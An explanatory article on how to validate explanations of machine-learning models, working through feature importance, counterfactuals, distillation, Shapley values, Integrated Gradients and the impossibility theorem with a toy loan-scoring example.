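# Validating explanations of machine-learning models with feature importance, counterfactuals and distillation

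## What does it mean to validate an explanation of a model?

An explanation of a machine-learning model is a statement, score, rule or simpler model meant to show why the model gave an output. Doctors use explanations to decide whether to rely on a diagnosis, developers use them to find faults, and lenders have to give them to applicants they reject. Validating an explanation means checking it against the model, because an explanation can make sense and still be wrong about what the model did. Explainable AI, the field that produces these explanations, has no settled way to check them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed measures of explanation quality and found more than 400 measures, which it sorted into 41 groups. Much of this work uses three techniques: scoring the importance of inputs, changing inputs to see whether the output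 changes, and training a simpler model to imitate the original.

### From features to a score

A trained model is a function that takes in a list of features, which are recorded facts about a case (a patient's age, the brightness of a pixel, a word in a sentence), and returns a score. A rule then turns the score into a decision. In supervised learning, the most common way to build such a function, engineers collect past cases with known outcomes and adjust the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are close to those outcomes. The aim is to predict well on new cases as well as to fit the old ones (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI needs formalization*). This procedure does not specify which features the function should use.

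Take a lender whose model reads two features of each applicant. I is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 if not; J is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 if not. The model computes

score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·J

and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The product I·J equals 1 when the applicant has both a high income and a steady job, and 0 otherwise. The lender's files also hold a third feature, A, which is 1 for applicants with a long address history. The model ignores A. In the files, however, A equalled J for every past applicant: everyone with a steady job also had a long address history, and nobody else did. Half of the past applicants had a high income and half had a steady job, and the two were independent, so that knowing one gave no hint of the other.

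Suppose someone replaces J with A in the formula. The new model gives every past applicant the same score as the old one. The two models differ only on people such as an applicant with a steady job who has just moved house, and the files contain no such person, so no one can tell the models apart from their record of correct predictions, however long it is.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) produced the same problem deliberately in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. In one version, they added a coloured square in the upper-left corner that correlated with the type of garment. The square was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. As they strengthened this correlation, the networks became more accurate on test images that preserved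 it and less accurate on images where the squares were random. Someone who tested the networks only on the first set of images would have mistaken their increasing reliance on the square for improvement at recognising clothes.

### Accurate, faithful, plausible, stable

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model, whether or not the model's predictions are accurate. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates "decision accuracy" from "explanation accuracy" for this reason. An accurate model can have an unfaithful explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a wrong prediction can also come with a perfectly faithful explanation. If the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, "the model gave you a low score because you have no steady job" may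 still accurately describe why the model gave that score.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model does not establish whether the world works the way the model does. For example, a faithful explanation of the loan model can show that the score depends on having a steady job without showing that steady jobs cause people to repay.

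An explanation is faithful if it is accurate about the model. It can be accurate about what the model does, meaning which outputs go with which inputs, or about how the model does it, meaning the steps of the computation. Different steps can lead to the same outputs. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give the example of sorting algorithms, which can put the same list into the same order by different steps. "The score is high only for applicants with both features" is faithful to what the loan model does, but it doesn't specify whether the lender's computer multiplies I by J or looks the answer up in a table. Researchers have turned the general idea of faithfulness into several formal definitions that sometimes contradict one another.

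An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. The standard statement of this difference is in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) about software that processes language. They complained that researchers often confused the two properties, or measured one and reported the other. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the explanation beside it describes how the model reached its conclusion. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge would arguably be better off without one.

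The loan model shows how easily this can happen. US lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation of this rule, examined in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Suppose the lender's notice to an applicant without a steady job gives a short address history as the reason. The applicant would probably accept this, and so would an auditor who went through the files, since every past applicant without a steady job also had a short address history. The notice would still be false, because the model does not take address history as an input.

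Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show how far apart the two properties can be. A copy of all the model's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could understand it. A developer could instead ask the users which features they would have relied on and give them their own answers as the explanation. The users would find it entirely convincing, but it would have no connection with the model.

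An explanation can help people work better with a model without being faithful to how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so their results improve, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is a convincing objection to asking people whether an explanation looks right. It is weaker when people use the explanation to predict the model's next output, because their predictions can be checked against that output. Even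 then, as Lyu and colleagues note, a poor result may only mean that people could not follow the explanation.

Some experimental evidence supports the separation. In the clothing experiment, the researchers also tried training methods that push a network's explanations towards the garment and away from the background. These methods improved the look of the explanations far more than the networks' behaviour. One measure of agreement with the garment's outline rose by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points, and the explanations did not become reliably more faithful.

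Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how explanations affect readers. They gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems together with a language model's answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answers judged 57.3% of them correct, compared with 66.0% for people who also saw an argument for each answer. The second group was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but by a smaller margin (58.3% against 53.8%), and with 25 people in each group neither difference is precise. A more informative result is that participants found these arguments, which a different model had written, more helpful for understanding how the answering model had reached its answer than that model's own intermediate reasoning.

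Lastly, an explanation is stable if it changes little when the input, the random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices) or a setting of the method changes in a way that should not matter. The *Unifying VXAI* review splits this into two requirements: similar cases should receive similar explanations, and repeated runs on one case should agree. A stable explanation can still be false. An explanation that gives address history as the reason for every refusal is perfectly stable, but it is false of the loan model. Instability does not prove an explanation wrong either. Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. A model might recognise the first by body shape and the second by ear shape, so a faithful explanation would have to change too.

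### Checking without an answer key

Anyone can tell whether an explanation of the loan model is faithful to its behaviour by looking at the formula. The model is readable, meaning a person can follow its workings directly, as with a short equation or a small decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions. A large neural network is not readable, so people usually have to rely on a post hoc explanation, which is made after training for a model that was not designed to be readable.

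Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model's readability is a claim that needs testing, not a guarantee. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that assigns a weight to each word. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation of what the network relied on until later studies cast doubt on that reading.

An explanation of an opaque model is hard to validate mainly because there may be no short, correct account of the model's decision to compare it with, even for a neural network's owner, who can see every parameter. It may not even be clear what would count as correct. Haufe and colleagues observe that the inventors of LIME, a popular method for scoring features, never specified which features it should pick out, so the method ended up defining what it was meant to measure.

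The phrase "ground truth" is ambiguous. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features responsible for an outcome in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction. A faithful explanation identifies the features that influence the prediction. If the loan model ignores address history, a faithful explanation must leave it out, even if people with long address histories repay more often. One could test whether a feature influences the model by removing it and watching the score, but this usually means putting something else in its place. The resulting input may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model treats ordinary cases. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore use artificial data from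 which they can remove parts without this problem. This shows which features influence the prediction, but only for models trained on artificial data.

Everyone else has to reason backwards. If this explanation were true of the model, what else would have to hold? Because nobody can observe the decision process directly, writes the author of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions behind the tests in use:

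- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. It follows that an explanation which can itself make predictions, such as a list of rules, should make the same ones as the model.
- A model that treats similar inputs alike does so for similar reasons. Its explanations for those inputs should therefore be similar too.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Erasing the parts that an explanation ranks highest should then change the output.

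All three can fail. The first fails for the sorting algorithms and the second fails for the cat photographs. The third fails for the loan model because its formula multiplies I and J, so what a high income contributes depends on whether the applicant has a steady job.

A failed test is evidence against an explanation only to the extent that the test's assumption holds, and a passed test shows only that one expected consequence of a correct explanation was observed. Lyu and colleagues note that many such tests check conditions that a faithful explanation must meet but an unfaithful one may also meet, though each test passed can reasonably increase confidence. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input where it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with the question of whether an explanation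 is faithful enough to be useful, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. There is separate disagreement about how much trust in the model such a result would justify.

### Three methods, each with two roles

Feature importance, also called attribution, gives each input feature a number for how much it mattered. A loan applicant, for example, would get three numbers, one each for income, job and address history. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares these scores to ordinary statistics. An average can answer only some questions about the data it summarises, and anyone who reports an importance score likewise has to say which question it answers. Importance scores can also be used to check other kinds of explanation. For models that give a label and a written justification, Lyu and colleagues describe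 one test that computes which input words mattered for the label and which mattered for the justification, then checks whether they match. This test can be no more reliable than the method used to compute importance.

A counterfactual input is a changed version of an input, which a tester feeds to the model to see whether the output changes. To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for a small change that would have led to a different decision and reports it, as in "with a steady job, you would have been approved". To check an existing explanation, a tester works out what it implies about a changed input and runs the model on that input. The principle, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes as a general test, is that reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's outputs on similar cases. If the lender's notice gives address history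 as the reason, then changing A while leaving I and J alone should change the score, but it does not. Tests of this sort are somewhat circular. Lyu and colleagues point out that testing an explanation by removing features and observing the output in effect treats one explanation method, the one that works by removing features, as the truth by which to judge the others.

Distillation means training a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate another model's outputs. A small decision tree distilled from a neural network can itself serve as the explanation because a person can read it. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the original's on a stated set of inputs. Distillation can also be used to test other explanations. Researchers train a student model to predict the original's outputs, once with the explanations and once without them. If the explanations contain information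 about the original, the student should predict better with them. The improvement is one measure of simulatability, which is how well an observer with the explanation can predict the model's outputs. This measure can mislead because an explanation may reveal the output without giving the reasons for it. For example, the student may be able to infer the original's label just from the word "not" in a justification.

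## What does a feature-importance score tell you about a model?

A feature-importance score measures how much a model's output changes when a feature is removed, so whoever computes the score must decide what to put in the feature's place. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reviewed 105 works on such scores in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that every method depends on choices of this kind.

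A feature's importance score depends heavily on the method used to compute it. The loan model is score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·J, where I indicates a high income and J a steady job. The model ignores A, a long address history, which always equalled J in the files. Five common methods give J importance scores ranging from 0.09 to 0.6, and none of these is a mistake, because the methods measure different things.

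### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001. It needs a dataset with known outcomes and a loss, which is a number for how far the model's predictions are from those outcomes. The analyst measures the average loss, shuffles one feature's values among the cases while leaving everything else in place, and measures the loss again:

importance of feature j = average loss with j shuffled − average loss with the original data

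Suppose the lender's scores are correct probabilities, so that 80% of the applicants who score 0.8 repay and 20% of those who score 0.2 do. If the loss is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for not), the average loss is 0.16. Shuffling J gives half of the applicants a value that differs from their own. Half of those have a high income, and their scores move by 0.6. This affects a quarter of all applicants, so it adds 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.09 to the average loss, which is the importance of J. The same calculation gives 0.09 for I and 0 for A.

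Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the loss after shuffling a feature by the loss before, instead of subtracting, and call the ratio model reliance. A reliance of 1 means shuffling leaves the loss unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles the loss. The loan model's reliance on J is 0.25/0.16, or about 1.56.

These numbers measure how much one model's accuracy over a whole dataset depends on a feature. They do not explain the decision about any particular applicant, and they may not hold for another model that predicts equally well. If the lender replaced J with A in the formula, the new model would be just as accurate on the files, but its reliance would be 1.56 on address history and 1 on jobs. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose reporting the highest and lowest reliance among all models of a given type that predict nearly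 as well as the best. They used this range to study COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, without access to the program. They concluded that race, sex and their likely stand-ins were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models that accurately imitated COMPAS relied on those features as much as COMPAS did.

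Shuffling has a further problem when features are correlated. If J moves and A stays put, the data suddenly contain people with steady jobs and short address histories, although the lender has never seen one. This does no harm in a model that ignores A. But consider a different model:

score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·(2J − A)

Since A equalled J for every past applicant, so did 2J − A, and this model gives all of them the same scores as the original. Yet shuffling J now raises the average loss by 0.36, four times as much as before. The extra loss comes from combinations that no past applicant had, such as a high income with a steady job and a short address history, which gets a meaningless score of 1.4.

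Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that trained models often behave like this, because nothing in the training data determines what they do with combinations of feature values that never occurred. Their example is a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values among patients means testing the model on pregnant men. They also simulated data whose outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. With independent features, linear models, neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) all ranked the features correctly. When two of the features were given a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked that pair above three features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

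One recommended remedy is to retrain the model without the feature and check how much accuracy drops. This avoids impossible inputs, but it measures whether some model could be accurate without the feature. A lender who retrained without J would lose no accuracy, since the new model could use A, and might wrongly conclude that the existing model does not depend on jobs.

### The gradient

The other four methods are local, meaning that they explain the output for a single input. The simplest is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature while the others stay fixed:

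importance of feature j = ∂f/∂xⱼ, calculated at the input being explained

The slopes are calculated as though the yes-or-no features could take values between 0 and 1. For an applicant with I = J = A = 1, the slope is 0.6·J = 0.6 for I, 0.6·I = 0.6 for J, and 0 for A. For an applicant with neither a high income nor a steady job, all three slopes are 0, because a small change to only one of I and J leaves their product at 0.

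A gradient measures how the output would respond to a very small change in a feature, so it can miss a feature when only a larger change would affect the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Neural networks contain many such flat stretches.

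### LIME

Some inputs have no useful slope. A word is either in an email or not, and nudging one pixel of a photograph reveals little that a person could use. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME for such cases. It approximates the model near one input with a small linear model, in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise and that a program can switch off, such as words or patches of an image.
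2. Make many altered copies by switching off parts at random, and record the original model's output f(z) for each copy z.
3. Give each copy a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D(x,z) is its distance from the input x. Copies far from x count for less, and the setting σ determines how quickly the weight falls.
4. Find the linear model g, using no more than K parts, that makes the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

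The coefficients of g are the importance scores. For the successful loan applicant, let "off" mean 0. If σ is so large that all eight combinations of the three features count equally, the best linear model gives I and J a coefficient of 0.3 each and A a coefficient of 0. The fit is rough, predicting 0.65 for this applicant, whose real score is 0.8. As σ shrinks, the copies with only one feature off dominate the fit, and the coefficients of I and J approach 0.6. A LIME score thus indicates which parts best account for the model's outputs in a neighbourhood whose size the analyst chooses.

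Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the chosen parts of the input may be unable to express what the model does. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of image patches will explain why. The model f may also be too nonlinear, even close to the input, for any linear model g to fit it, though LIME's user can detect this by checking how well g matches f on the altered copies of the input.

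LIME exposed a bad model in its developers' own tests. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on held-out messages. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Since the researchers could confirm in the data that this header word predicted the group, the example doesn't depend on LIME being faithful in general.

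### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members in game theory. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to model predictions in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper about the software package of that name. The method became widely known as SHAP, the version Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

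Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time. Before anything is known, the best guess at the score is the average over all applicants. Each new fact moves the guess, until the last one brings it to the actual score. How far a fact moves it depends on what is already known, so the Shapley value averages the movement over every possible order. Write v(S) for the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. With M features in all, and s features in S, the value for feature i is

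φᵢ = Σ [s!·(M − s − 1)!/M!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one feature and 1/3 when S holds both of the others.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction; an absent feature must get zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall. LIME's usual weights break at least one of these conditions, but Lundberg and Lee found different weights that make its regression calculate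 Shapley values. This method, Kernel SHAP, is useful because it can estimate the values from a sample of the possible sets of features. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical.

The proof starts from a given v. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argued that the uniqueness claim was meaningless because researchers had defined v in several ways, with very different results. Most of the later argument concerns two of these definitions.

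### Independent draws or conditioning

One definition fills in the unknown features with values drawn from the data without regard to the known ones. These are marginal Shapley values:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's known values and X_rest for random values of the others. The alternative is to average only over people who share the applicant's known values, which gives conditional Shapley values:

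v(S) = E[f(X), given that X_S = x_S]

The two agree when the features are independent. In the lender's files J and A are not. For the applicant with I = J = A = 1, the expected scores are:

| Known features | Independent draws | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| I | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| J | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| I and J | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| I and A | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| J and A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
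| I, J and A | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The columns differ in two rows because conditioning uses the relationship between A and J, which independent draws ignore. If we know only that A = 1, we can infer that J = 1, so conditioning raises the expected score from 0.35 to 0.50. If we also know the value of I, conditioning raises the expected score to 0.80.

With independent draws, the importance of I is

(1/3)(0.50 − 0.35) + (1/6)(0.80 − 0.50) + (1/6)(0.50 − 0.35) + (1/3)(0.80 − 0.50) = 0.225

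The four terms cover the cases in which nothing, only J, only A, or both J and A come before I. J plays the same part in the formula as I, so its importance is also 0.225. Adding A never changes the expected score, so A's importance is 0.

Conditioning gives A

(1/3)(0.50 − 0.35) + (1/6)(0.80 − 0.50) + (1/6)(0.50 − 0.50) + (1/3)(0.80 − 0.80) = 0.10

J also gets 0.10, since J and A carry the same information, and I gets 0.25. Each set of values adds up to 0.45, the difference between this applicant's score of 0.80 and the average of 0.35. But conditioning gives credit to a feature the model never uses.

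Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional averages but approximated these with independent draws because they are hard to estimate. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the conditional definition was wrong and that independent draws were correct. They reasoned that a program's inputs cause its output, and that one finds the effect of a cause by setting its value and leaving the other causes unchanged. They distinguished a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. In the lender's case, a real applicant with a long address history probably has a steady job, but typing A = 1 into the program does not change the entry for J. On this view, independent draws are correct whatever the causal relations among the real features.

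Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value, and replaced up to ten features, in rank order, with their averages. Predicted risk fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking. This was to be expected, since for a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument more than it tests it, but the argument is sound for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

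Conditioning did better in their other experiment. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a type of linear model that tends to keep one feature from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because a gene could score highly even if the model had dropped it in favour of a correlated neighbour. The researchers were using the model only to study the disease.

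Conditional values can also show whether a model has indirect access to a feature its builders left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index still received conditional importance because it is correlated with the features the model used. An auditor might want to know whether a model has indirect access to race or sex, though simple correlations between features would often show this too.

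The disagreement has continued. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound from a causal point of view. *shapr* argues that marginal values mislead when features depend heavily on one another, because they come partly from inputs that could hardly occur. The model containing 2J − A supports both objections. For the same applicant, its marginal values are 0.225 for I, 0.45 for J and −0.225 for A. These are faithful to the formula, but they depend on scores for kinds of people who have never applied. Its conditional values are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, the same as the original model's, because conditioning uses only the kinds of applicants in the files, on which the two models agree.

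Marginal values are therefore the right choice for finding out which inputs the model uses, so the lender needs them for a notice that must name the factors actually considered. Conditional values are right for finding out how much a fact about a person reveals about the score they will get. If an analyst reports "the SHAP value" of address history without saying which version it is, readers can't tell whether the model uses address history.

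### Integrated Gradients

Shapley values require many runs of the model, which is expensive for an image with thousands of pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients for neural networks as a cheaper way to get scores that add up. It starts from a reference input x′, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up each feature's slope along the way:

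importance of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the slope at 20 to 300 points on the line. Suppose the reference for the loan applicant is I = J = A = 0. At a fraction α of the way along the line, all three features equal α and the slope for I is 0.6α. This slope averages 0.3 over the line, so I gets an importance of 0.3. J also gets 0.3 and A gets 0. These add up to 0.6, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.8 and the reference score of 0.2. For the function that rises and then goes flat, Integrated Gradients gives x an importance of 1, where the plain gradient gave 0. Because the method divides up the change in output between a reference and the input, its scores have meaning only relative to that reference.

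Integrated Gradients can divide the change in a model's output differently from a Shapley value with the same reference. For example, suppose the model returns the smaller of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley value gives each number half, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

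They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain desirable conditions. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved corrected versions from different sets of conditions. Even a correct proof of this type shows only that a method follows from certain conditions, not that scores meeting those conditions are useful for a particular purpose.

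### The impossibility theorem

People often use feature-importance scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. If the loan applicant lost the job, the model's output would fall by 0.6, but the marginal Shapley value of J is 0.225 and its Integrated Gradients score is 0.3. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that we cannot safely infer from a positive score that raising the feature raises the output, or from a score of zero that the feature makes no difference. The paper points to a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival.

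Two short functions show the problem. Let the reference be x = 0 and the input x = 1, and compare

f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the reference, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 1. Because x is the only feature, any method whose scores add up to the change in output must give it an importance of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. If x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. The score accurately describes the total change in output between the reference and the input, but it doesn't show how the output would respond to a further change in x.

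A score of zero can also mislead. The function |x − 0.5| + 0.5 equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a score based on the difference between those outputs gives x an importance of 0. Near x = 1, however, the function is identical to f(x) = x and just as sensitive to changes in x.

The theorem applies to scores with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output over the reference values.
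- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the one that its own function would get alone.

Marginal SHAP has both properties, and Integrated Gradients has them too under mild conditions on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously over the range of changes the user wants to know about, for example a credit score 20 points higher or lower, and that the reference includes some values outside that range. (The proof could be extended to features with more than a few distinct values, but not to yes-or-no features like the lender's.) The second is that the model could be any member of a family rich enough to include functions that behave in any way at all inside the range and continue as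 straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour inside the range, say a steady rise, and any chosen importance score, say 5. The model uses only this feature and continues outside the range as a straight line whose slope can be chosen freely. By completeness and linearity, the feature's score is the model's output at the input minus its average output over the reference. Some of the reference lies outside the range, so changing the slope changes that average without affecting anything inside, and some slope makes the score exactly 5. The same construction works for a steady fall, so someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the model rises or falls inside the range.

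Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any rule that uses the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has. The rule's chance of being right about the least favourable model with one behaviour, plus its chance of being right about the least favourable model with the other, can never exceed 1. A coin toss already reaches 1, because it has a one-half chance of being right in each case.

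The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so it leaves open whether importance scores work for the models people usually train. Someone who knows more about a model than that it is a neural network may be able to rule out the unfavourable cases. The researchers tried to answer this question in two ways. They first considered a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable references, the importance score at x = 1 had the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

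### Ten networks on eight datasets

They then ran experiments on five tabular datasets (the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess results, the location of proteins in bacteria, and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, items of clothing, and small photographs in ten classes). For each dataset they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They computed importance scores for 20 test examples per network and used them for two tasks. The recourse task was to say whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The spurious-feature task was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, meaning it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They found the correct answers by running the network on 20 versions of the example, with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

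SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, three simpler local methods (the gradient, a smoothed version of it, and LIME) sometimes did much better. On images, no method did much better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough that the slope at one input describes the network's behavior fairly far from that input.

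The image results are less surprising than the results for tables. The researchers treated each pixel as a feature, and a small change to one pixel seldom matters much. They also computed SHAP scores for images by masking groups of pixels, which is an imprecise way to study a single pixel. The results for tables are more worrying because people often use SHAP on tabular data.

The theorem does not cover some cases. If the model is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, and all the methods recover it. If the user cares only about very small changes, the gradient always works, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail because they also depend on the model's behaviour at a distant reference. LIME and the gradient lack completeness, so the theorem does not cover them, although the experiments show that they can fail too. The theorem is about what scores with completeness and linearity,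 such as those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, fail to reveal. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, which is a different claim.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature within some range, pick values at random from that range, run the model on each, and see whether the output moves. If the output does not depend on the feature, this test never reports that it does. The chance of detecting a real dependence after n runs is

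1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting and L is a limit on how steep the model can be. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, five runs detect a dependence on a single feature 92% of the time. The cost increases exponentially when several features may act together: for ten features, the researchers put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. It also requires a known limit on steepness, which may be hard to establish for a large network. For the loan applicant one run is enough. Setting J to 0 and reading off the new score of 0.2 gives the effect of losing the job, which none of the Shapley values did.

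### Scores for features inside a language model

Importance methods can also explain a network's internal activity. Researchers often study language models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero at any moment. Each number is called a feature, and many seem to correspond to a recognisable topic or tone. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether SHAP can identify which of these features affect what the model does.

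One study used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its layers. The researchers trained two small classifiers, called probes, to judge from these features whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. The researchers then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of the gradient to score how important each feature was to the probes. To check the scores, they increased 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far its next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

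The scores only weakly indicated which features had large effects. The rank correlation between a feature's SHAP score and the size of its effect was 0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for the neural probe, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients did about as well, at 0.278 on the neural probe. The methods' scores correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was poor evidence that any of them was right about GPT-2.

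SHAP did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's own coefficients did better, at 0.410. The way SHAP scores are calculated may explain this. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by its average value in the test sentences minus its average value in the reference sentences. Both sets came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely a matter of chance. Scores for individual sentences don't have this problem, and they indicated direction somewhat better than the averages, though still weakly.

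SHAP explained the probes, and its values for the linear probe were exact, so these figures are not simply SHAP's error rate. Much of the mismatch may arise because a probe can recognise sentiment from features that GPT-2 does not use to choose the next word. The same mismatch can arise whenever importance scores from a probe are used to explain a language model. The test covered only one small model, one layer and one task.

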